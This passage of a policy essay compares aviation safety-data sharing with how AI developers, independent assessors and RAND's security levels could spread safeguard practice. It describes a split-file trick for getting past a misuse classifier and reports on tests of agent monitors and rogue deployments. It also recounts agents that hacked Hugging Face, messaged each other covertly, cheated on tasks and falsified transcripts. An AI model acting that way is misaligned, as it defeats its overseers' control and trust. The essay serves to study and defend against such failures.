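A similar system for AI could have spread firm A's repair for its split-file flaw, a repair that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not clearly cover. A neutral body might tell all developers to check the files in a conversation together, without revealing whose classifier had failed. Unlike an alert about pilots forgetting to set their flaps, a public alert about split files would give attackers something to try on every developer that had not made the repair. Warning developers privately first would reduce this danger.

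### The 83% fall in fatality risk

CAST's best-known claim is that it reduced the fatality risk of American commercial aviation by 83% between 1998 and 2008. AeroSafety World repeats the figure without explaining how the team calculated it. Analysts often measure fatality risk in "full losses", where a crash that kills half the people aboard counts as half a loss.

Suppose airlines make 10 million flights a year and have one crash that kills everyone aboard and one that kills half. That is equivalent to 1.5 full losses, or 0.15 per million flights. A fall of 83% would leave about 0.026 per million, or one full loss roughly every four years. Most years would then have no deaths, so a fair comparison has to average several years, and even then one bad crash can change the result a lot. In February 2009, just after the period ended, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people.

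The 83% figure is also weak evidence for pooling protected data. Corey Stephens of the FAA told the magazine that ASIAS grew out of CAST's success, when CAST's members wanted to keep going after risk had fallen. CAST had worked largely from investigations of past crashes, which are mostly public, so the figure is better evidence for agreeing on remedies and carrying them out. Even so, nobody can say how much of the fall CAST caused, since aircraft and warning systems were improving anyway.

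The pool was meant to reveal hazards before they caused accidents. CAST's next goal was to halve risk from its 2010 level by 2025.

### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet, operated by PSA Airlines, collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. It was the deadliest American air accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

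The helicopter was following a published route that ran along the river and passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet over the eastern shore would have had about 75 feet of clearance below a landing jet. This one was at about 278 feet. The controller had agreed to "visual separation", which meant that the helicopter's crew would keep clear of the jet by watching it.

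Several databases held warnings. The counts below come from the NTSB's final report. They cover different periods, and some include the same events.

| Source | What it held on airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP reports from pilots | 85 reports of close calls, 2020–2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Mandatory reports from controllers | 90 reports of close calls, 2013–2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
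| ASRS | 33 reports of close calls, 1988–2024 | Anyone |
| FOQA | 78 cockpit orders to climb or descend because of a helicopter, 2021–2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| ARIA, an automatic risk detector | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, 2021–2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| PDARS, a record of flight paths | 348 passes within 500 feet, 2018–2025 | FAA air traffic staff |
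| Army near-miss reports | None | The Army |

The ARIA figure overstates the danger, because many of those passes were probably routine cases of visual separation. But in 85 of the passes, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

The organisations flying the aircraft could see little of this. The Army did not belong to ASIAS, ask the FAA for data or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. It therefore did not know that about half the helicopter flights through that part of the route in the 13 months to the end of January 2025 had gone above the height limit at least once. PSA did belong to ASIAS, but saw its results three to six months late and had no access to the ARIA or PDARS records. The pilots' and controllers' unions, which help to review voluntary reports, told investigators that they had not identified the risk either.

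Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had been in a close call. A collision warning tells an airliner's pilots to climb or descend, but the crew of a helicopter without the same equipment may never hear about it. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's written testimony to Congress, describes an operator that changed its procedures once it learned of its part in such events.

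### Why nobody acted

Secrecy explains only part of the failure, because the FAA's own air traffic branch had access to nearly all of these sources. Its automatic detector flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. The branch used the PDARS records mostly to study how efficiently traffic moved.

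By one pooled measure, the airport even looked safer than average, since pilots there received 13.9 collision-avoidance orders per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationally. But the equipment does not give these orders close to the ground, where airliners and helicopters were meeting, because too many would be false alarms. It can give a milder warning there, but about half the airliners using the airport did not save those warnings in their flight data. ASIAS did identify some risk near two bridges farther away, where aircraft fly higher.

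The FAA also had no single definition of a dangerously close encounter. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026), the head of the board's safety data group, reports that the first estimates investigators received conflicted with later ones. If an airport's count depends on who does the counting, nobody can tell whether the airport is becoming less safe.

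Some controllers at the airport had recognized the danger without any database. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the route. FAA managers did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The agency also refused to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to movements on the airfield.

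The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts the route's position, and the FAA's failure to review its data and act on warnings, first among the causes. It lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. Public access alone was not enough, since anybody could have read the 33 ASRS reports. But those reports were a tiny sample of the encounters, and a public count of 348 passes within 500 feet would have been harder to ignore.

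Confidentiality also hampered the investigators. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only for information related to specific airline accidents. The programme's executive board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from it. In this case, the NTSB got limited access to aggregated data. The Washington Examiner's article *NTSB* reports that when investigators wanted more detail from an FAA database, the air traffic branch declined because it feared duplicating work. Anyone designing a similar pool should settle in advance what investigators will receive after a disaster, because members will be least willing to open the records when they may be at fault.

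### What the board recommended

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, several of them about data. It asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and to publish a database of where they happen. It asked for a process to notify the people involved in a near collision while the records still exist. It recommended that the Army monitor its helicopters' flight data and find out why its pilots seldom file reports. It also recommended that the Transportation Department's inspector general audit how the air traffic branch manages safety and shares data, and publish the results.

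A public database of encounters between aircraft would take one kind of information out of the closed pool. Radar already records where aircraft fly, so publishing the distances between them would not reveal any pilot's admission of error and should not make pilots less willing to report. Protection makes most sense for information that people would otherwise stop providing.

In February 2026 Homendy told a Senate hearing that the FAA had begun to evaluate its data but still had no simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, later acknowledged to senators that the agency had failed to act on its data, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements*. In May the aviation news service AIN (2026) reported that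 the FAA's analysis had revealed a "structural reliance on visual separation" where that was not safe enough, and that the agency had issued a notice restricting the practice. The inspector general planned to begin the audit by September, according to the aviation news service The Air Current.

Congress may make some of this compulsory. The April text of the ALERT Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), has sections on close encounters and on notifying people about them. The NTSB had already said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the actions required by the March version would address the recommendations once agencies completed them.

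### De-identification with six contributors

It is much easier to hide which of 45 airlines filed a report than which of the Frontier Model Forum's six members did. Suppose firm A reports to a pool that somebody got past its classifier, and the pool removes A's name. Suppose also that four of the six firms accept file uploads, and that two of those four, A and B, send flagged requests to a weaker model. The table shows how many firms could be the source as the report gives more detail.

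| What the report reveals | Possible sources, to an outsider | Possible sources, to firm B |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier failed | 6 | 5 |
| The attacker used uploaded files | 4 | 3 |
| The system sends flagged requests to a weaker model | 2 | 1 |

Firm B can rule itself out, so two details are enough for it to identify A as the source. If the same details ruled out the same shares of 45 airlines, 15 would still fit. The pool could leave out the last detail, but B needs it most, since B runs the same kind of system and probably has the same flaw. In a small group, the member that would benefit most from a report can often identify its author most easily.

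Averages can also reveal a single firm's result. If five firms block 70% of dangerous requests on average and the figure rises to 74.2% when A joins, anyone can work out that A blocks about 95% (6 × 74.2 − 5 × 70 ≈ 95). The pool could avoid this by publishing only a broad range, or by waiting until several firms had joined before updating the average. A firm that blocks 70% would still learn from a range of 70% to 95% that another firm has a much better method.

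An AI pool therefore couldn't promise its members anonymity from one another, and would have to limit how they use the information instead. ASAP works this way, since the committee that reviews a report includes the airline's managers, and the pilot relies on the rule against punishing her. The Forum's agreement already allows members to use shared information only for safety and security. But a private agreement cannot bind a court or a regulator as a statute can, and a firm that admits a flaw may worry more about lawsuits than about its competitors.

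Congress could pass a law like 49 USC 40123 for AI, but it should copy the exceptions too. A developer that keeps selling a model when it knows the classifier is failing has made a deliberate choice, unlike an airline pilot who forgets the flaps. If the law barred any use of reports about such choices in enforcement, companies could gain immunity by reporting their own misconduct. The ASAP committee refuses reports of gross negligence, which suggests a reasonable limit.

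Individual AI employees would need a different incentive to report faults than pilots do. ASRS can offer pilots something valuable because the FAA controls their licences. AI engineers have no such licence, and are more likely to fear dismissal or a claim that they broke a confidentiality agreement. Only their employer, or a law that restrains it, can remove those fears. Their anonymity would also be hard to protect, because perhaps five people know about the fault being reported.

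### What would count as a close encounter in AI?

Aviation can measure near misses by distance. AI safeguards have no obvious equivalent, but a developer could count the layers of protection that an attack had not got past when it failed. Suppose that a request for help with a pathogen has to get past a classifier, the model's own training to refuse and a check on the finished answer. If the classifier misses the request but the model refuses it, the margin is two layers. If the model also complies and only the final check stops the answer, the margin is one layer. For agents, an attempt to leave a test environment might count as a near miss if only the last barrier stopped it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would count as a collision rather than a near miss.

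The measure is crude because three layers built from the same training data may all fail together, but two companies could apply it in the same way. If each company's staff decided for themselves which incidents were serious, the industry might repeat the FAA's experience of 874 alerts and no near collisions.

A harder problem is that a classifier keeps no record of what it failed to recognise, whereas radar records an aircraft whether or not anybody is worried about it. Counting blocked requests would be misleading, because a worse classifier blocks fewer and so looks safer, just as the Washington airport looked safer on a measure that didn't work near the ground. Developers would have to recheck a random sample of conversations with a slower, more careful system. If a company rechecked 10,000 out of a million conversations and found three that its classifier should have stopped, its best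 estimate would be 300, but with so few found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 880. Pooling samples from six companies would narrow the range for the industry, but not for any one company.

A common definition would also help developers decide whom to tell. If firm A's last layer of safeguards stops a user who has already obtained half a protocol from firm B, B is in the same position as the helicopter operators, because its own logs may not show that anything went wrong. The Forum's members can warn each other of such threats, separately from any duty to report incidents to the government. B would need the warning within days, while it still had the conversations and the user still had an account.

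## Independent assessors who see several developers' safeguards

When six developers pool reports of failures, they can hardly hide which of them reported a given failure. An independent assessor is an outside body, such as a government institute, an evaluator or an auditor, to which a developer gives non-public access. A single assessor could avoid this exposure by examining all six developers separately and telling none of them about the others. To spread good practice, it has to apply what it learned at one firm when it works with the next.

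### What an assessor can pass on

In the earlier hypothetical example, in which users split a forbidden question between two files, firm B settled for a weaker fix than firm A's. An assessor that had run the same 200 versions of the trick at both firms would know that a better fix existed.

It could tell B this privately, without naming A, but that alone would give B nothing to copy. It would help B more to suggest that B's classifier read all the files in a conversation together, but that is A's fix, and A might call the advice a breach of confidence. It is safer for the assessor to recommend published methods, because what it saw at A then affects only which ones it recommends.

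The assessor could also publish a range, for instance that repaired systems let through 0.5% to 3% of split-file requests. A firm that has never had an assessor could then test its own system and compare the result.

An assessor that finds a way around one developer's safeguards could also publish nothing and add the technique to every later assessment, so that the next developer has to stop it to get a good report. This option needs the least disclosure, because the test belongs to the assessor. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, while METR's own methods and tasks circulate more widely among its staff, and METR eventually publishes much of that work.

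METR has tested one kind of safeguard at two competitors. METR's *Updates* records that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and that METR published the results in March 2026. That summer, a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities. If the testers at OpenAI started with the attacks that had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI benefited from Anthropic's mistakes without Anthropic telling it anything.

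Other developers gained much less. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two non-profits could not independently say where it had done so. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A third developer that wanted to know whether it had the same flaws would probably have to ask METR to evaluate its own safeguards.

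METR's precautions also limit what its own staff can learn from each other. METR gives each non-public model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating the model can see its output. A researcher working at one firm may therefore not know what a colleague found at another. An assessor that kept such barriers around everything would protect confidentiality but would not spread good practice. Sharing the tests but not the findings seems a reasonable compromise, although a new test for split files does hint to colleagues that the technique worked against some developer's safeguards.

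### One public report on four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the clearest example of an aggregated public finding. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report about all four. In the public report, METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

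The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies could still withdraw silently before approving the use of their information, and could redact or anonymise any non-public information. METR says it tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety".

METR's choice not to compare the companies matters most to anyone seeking a benchmark. A fifth developer can learn from the report that monitoring at four leading companies left room for small rogue deployments, but not which company monitored best, by how much, or what it did differently. METR could have reported the best and worst results without names, though the four companies might have identified one another. It could more safely list the monitoring practices that at least two of the four used, which would show the fifth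 developer what its competitors consider normal.

### The British and American government institutes

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that government researchers working with AI companies received access to the companies' models, classifiers and training data. Most outsiders get much less access. An assessor who has read two companies' training examples can see that one set omits a type of request the other covers, which comparing published scores would not reveal. The British institute plans to work out best practice with developers, and it could use such knowledge there without naming the company it came from.

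The institutes see only what companies show them in time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a problem with that model's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. The British institute could not run the tests it needed to check this. An assessor that can't run such tests doesn't know whether a repair works, so it can't recommend the repair to other developers.

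The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, is in a worse state. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and Congress had been asking why since August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

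Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear the government will now soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The centre might still be advising companies in private, but developers that don't work with it learn nothing from its tests, and the public can't tell whether its advice is good.

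### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made the same promise. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, who quotes the terms at length.

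| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, records of flagged behaviour, monitoring systems | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask it to redact |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI says reports will follow |
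| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, without settling its scope.

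Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and test four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. OpenAI may withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), in Spanish, adds that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may talk to, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

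A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in June. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The public can then see that there is a gap, which it could not see from the summary of the summer's monitoring exercise.

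The agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

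Other developers may still benefit from the pilots. Apollo's four claims would apply at any company, and once Apollo knows what evidence is needed to support them, it can expect the same evidence from its next client. But the first phase concentrates on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so it will probably reveal little about classifiers like the one in Fable 5, which guard against misuse by customers.

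Another limitation is that assessments are slow. If Apollo's team spent four months at each of six developers in turn, it would need two years to assess them all, and by then its findings from the first would be long out of date.

### What the Hugging Face reports teach other developers

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page report on its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page report on the same attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Few AI safeguard failures have been so public or analysed in public so thoroughly, so the reports are a fair test of how much a competitor can learn from an investigation.

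A competitor can learn a good deal about what to check from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. Any developer that runs thousands of agents at once can look for similar shared services. Many of the agents that first tried to cheat had unintentionally received impossible tasks, so a developer could also check that its tasks are possible before starting. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated, which is a reason to keep a second record that agents cannot alter.

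Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning over 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 verbatim excerpts, and the team paraphrased some of the others. A paraphrase is nearly as useful as the original to someone trying to avoid the same accident, but a researcher training a monitor to recognise such reasoning would have more need of the exact words.

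The reports give much less guidance on what to build. The independent investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI groups the repairs under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response, and admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The report also includes a few results. CyberScoop quotes its finding that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when they run with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. OpenAI also found that its automatic review system would have flagged "a multitude" of the agents' dangerous actions.

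A competitor can't do much with "a multitude" unless it also knows the miss rate and the number of false alarms. According to *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, the firm's experts thought the report left open which controls and standards the industry should adopt. Air accident investigators, by contrast, recommend changes and say who should make them. A future agreement between a developer and its investigators could ask for the same and let the investigators return a few months later to check whether the repairs worked.

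### What contracts and dependence do to the idea

The movement of knowledge that would spread good practice also worries developers. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If that applied only to individuals, an organisation could still send a different person to the second laboratory with tests improved by what it learned at the first. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not review Anthropic's risk reports while assessing OpenAI's models, as it did in 2026. Apollo Research also assessed competitors' models that year, one from Meta in May and one from OpenAI in July, according to its *Scheming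 research*.

Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause might not stop the evaluator from using what it learned at one firm when it works for another, but confidentiality agreements often limit use as well as disclosure. Under an agreement that limits use, the evaluator would have to separate the first firm's secrets from its own experience, as a safety engineer must when changing jobs.

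A contract could settle most of this in advance. It might let the assessor own any attack or test it devises, even on the developer's premises, and tell other clients the best result it has seen without naming the developer. Descriptions of the developer's design would stay confidential. A developer would lose little by agreeing, and would benefit from the same terms in its competitors' contracts. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators. As Reuters summarises them, the conditions cover control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, but do not address this question.

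An assessor's dependence on developers for access is harder to fix by contract. If an assessor raises its expectations and a developer fails to meet them, the developer can invite a more lenient assessor next time. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. It also reports that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, though Anthropic says evaluators with an established relationship decide what they publish. METR took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face incident but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admits that concern for its relationships with companies affected its decisions. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

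METR's candour is to its credit, but it suggests that an assessor that depends on the companies it assesses will find it easier to keep advising them privately than to keep criticising them publicly. A company has no reason to drop an assessor for private advice on how to improve, but it may well drop one whose published report makes it look worse than its rivals. Voluntary assessment can therefore spread good practice among the companies that invite it while giving outsiders little basis for judging them.

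An assessor that works with several developers also becomes an attractive target for attackers, and its vulnerabilities matter more with each developer that shares confidential information with it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Illinois's audits and the Paris call

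A legal duty would make it harder for a company to avoid assessment. Once Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, a developer covered by the law could not simply stop inviting auditors after a bad result. But if it could still choose and pay the auditor, it might look for a lenient one, as it can now. An auditor that checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework will pass a company that meets the requirements of a weak one. To raise the standard from one client to the next, the auditor needs a criterion from outside the company, and the law would have to allow for one.

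The French presidency announced the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. Developers that signed it undertake to disclose known risks and to provide ways of shutting their models down. Non-sensitive results of evaluations for misuse and loss of control would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews (2026).

Reports differ on who signed. Libnanews counts seven participating companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, counts ten, including Cohere. BetaKit also lists the governments of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

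The directory could still be useful if its entries are comparable. An entry on a biology classifier might give the assessor, the date, and the percentages of harmful and harmless requests in a standard test set that the classifier blocked. Any developer could run the same requests on its own system and see how far behind it was, without any entry having to describe a safeguard's design. If the directory only linked to each company's own summary, the figures would be as hard to compare as they are now.

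If developers decide which results are "non-sensitive", a company with a poor miss rate can call the figure sensitive for security reasons, much as it can leave the figure out of its reports under American state law. The assessor that ran the test is better placed to judge, because it knows which details would help an attacker and has less to lose from a bad score. It could also record in the directory that the developer has withheld a result.

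## RAND's security levels as a public benchmark drawn from private practice

An assessor working inside one developer can tell the others very little about what it saw there. RAND got around this problem by interviewing people from many organisations and publishing their combined judgement without linking any practice to a company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grades protection against theft from SL1 to SL5, according to the strength of attacker each level should withstand.

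A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of everything the developer spent on training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because they take up terabytes of storage and most people who use a model never need to read them directly, whereas an engineer can memorize the model's architecture.

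### How interviews became published levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security, and four more had previously worked at frontier organisations. The rest were government security officials, specialists from the security industry and experts on insider threats. RAND thanks some of them by name but doesn't say who held which view.

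RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by their money, skill, infrastructure and existing access. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories, ranging from password guessing and bribery to military takeover. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND generally included a method of attack only if there was evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a real system. It made exceptions for new attacks that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for attacks that several experts said had happened even though the evidence was not public. The list could therefore reflect secret knowledge without revealing which country carried out an operation or who the victim was.

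The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Each published score is a rough average, and RAND disregarded only opinions that existing evidence directly contradicted.

RAND used the scores to help place each defence, putting it in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it stops. As a made-up example, suppose the experts scored eavesdropping on the signals a computer gives off at 1 for amateurs, opportunists and criminals, 3 for ordinary state operations and 5 for a state's top priorities. Protection against it would start at SL4, where RAND does first recommend it. RAND then adjusted the results with the experts, for example to add backup layers in case one defence fails.

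| Level | Attackers it should withstand | New measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | 26 |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | 40 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | 40 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 41 |
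| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 17 |

The last column counts the entries in RAND's summary tables, about 165 in all, though splitting the entries differently would change the totals slightly. Each level also includes all the measures in the levels below it. SL5 adds the fewest measures but some of the most expensive, and RAND thought in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it.

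### Weight storage from SL1 to SL5

RAND's recommendations for storing weights become much stricter from one level to the next:

| Level | How a developer should store the weights |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Keep them inside the organisation, with at least 128-bit encryption |
| SL2 | Keep them only on servers, never on laptops, with 256-bit encryption and a system that manages the keys |
| SL3 | Manage storage centrally, on devices used for nothing else |
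| SL4 | Isolate the storage, guard it against eavesdropping and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Keep them on a completely isolated network, disguise the signals that the machines give off and mathematically verify key hardware |

The speed limit at SL4 relies on the weights being large. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, copying it would take 23 days, during which somebody might notice. That rate is still enough to send users more than 150,000 words of text a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

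RAND describes what type of control to use and against whom, but not which company uses it or how it is set up there. It gives precise settings for routine practices. At SL2, for example, staff must install security updates on their devices within seven days. Publishing that figure helps attackers little and is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. At SL4, RAND also tells companies to designate details of their own weight security as sensitive.

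RAND's method also hides its sources better than a pool of incident reports from six companies could. A reader can't tell from an average score of 3 who suggested a 5, or infer from a recommendation that any particular company follows it, since it may have come from a government official. However, developers can't learn from the report what their competitors do.

### Who uses the levels

The levels have become a common vocabulary for AI security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' safety policies, quotes one developer whose security levels are "generally aligned" with RAND's. The developer says this refers to RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures. The developer sets SL2 for a model that gives a certain amount of help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For a model that can automate AI research to a certain degree,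 it recommends SL4 but stresses that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must adopt this. The raters praised the developer for giving reasons for its levels but thought "generally" was vague.

The developer's condition for SL4 is understandable, because SL4 slows research and a company that adopted it alone might fall behind. But the condition means the developer has not clearly promised to reach SL4 if its competitors don't.

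Few outsiders know which levels companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4. The speaker added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". This is one person's estimate and is now well over a year old.

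The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to set out a "Security Goal" that helps to judge whether their security is adequate, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A company could use RAND's definitions to state this goal. If one developer aimed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders and another aimed only to stop opportunists, a regulator could see that the first had the harder goal, but not whether either had met its goal.

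Most of the work since 2024 has been on SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, brings together AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In March 2026 it produced the first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

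The draft begins with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. Developers would keep the weights in "enclaves", each within a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. Staff would have to carry any large transfer between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which could prevent developers from training a model across several distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the controls as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using it can see what they would have to change.

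Rival companies contributed to this standard more openly than they did to RAND's report. The draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief by name, and says that security engineers from frontier laboratories worked on its technical side. It adds that the people listed don't necessarily endorse all of it. Even with their help, Thiergart and colleagues say they are uncertain, partly because of "limited access to relevant information".

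### Checking a claim to meet SL3

If a developer announced that it meets SL3, outsiders could check very little of the claim. They could see its bug bounty programme, which RAND recommends from SL2 upwards, but they couldn't tell whether the company has two independent layers of security, searches its data centres for unauthorised devices or runs a programme to detect disloyal staff.

An independent assessor could check all three. Some SL3 measures refer to standards that auditors can already use, such as NIST SP 800-171, which US government contractors follow to protect sensitive information. RAND also recommends that an elite outside team attack the company's systems with access to their design and code, and the results would be good evidence. But RAND considers it difficult and sometimes controversial to judge whether a real system meets a level, because circumstances differ and experts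 disagree.

"SL3" can refer to a security goal or a list of measures. RAND defines it as a system that can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and separately lists the measures it estimates such a system needs at a minimum. An assessor can check whether a company has taken the measures but can't directly observe whether it would stop the attackers. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence, since RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that adopts RAND's goals but not its measures is therefore harder to assess.

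A developer that hasn't adopted every measure on RAND's lists can reasonably defend itself, because RAND wants the lists to inform security teams' decisions, not to replace them, and a company may achieve the same protection in another way. Someone should then check that the alternative works. An assessor could go through the about 106 measures that make up SL1 to SL3 and mark each one as met, replaced by something equivalent, or missing.

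Publishing the list of measures a company lacks would show thieves where it is vulnerable. A total, such as 98 out of 106, would reveal much less but could mislead, because RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A company missing only one measure could still lose its model if it had left an unprotected copy of the weights on a forgotten server. It would be better for the assessor to publish whether the company passes in every category of attack and share the detailed list only with the company.

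### What developers do and what experts recommend

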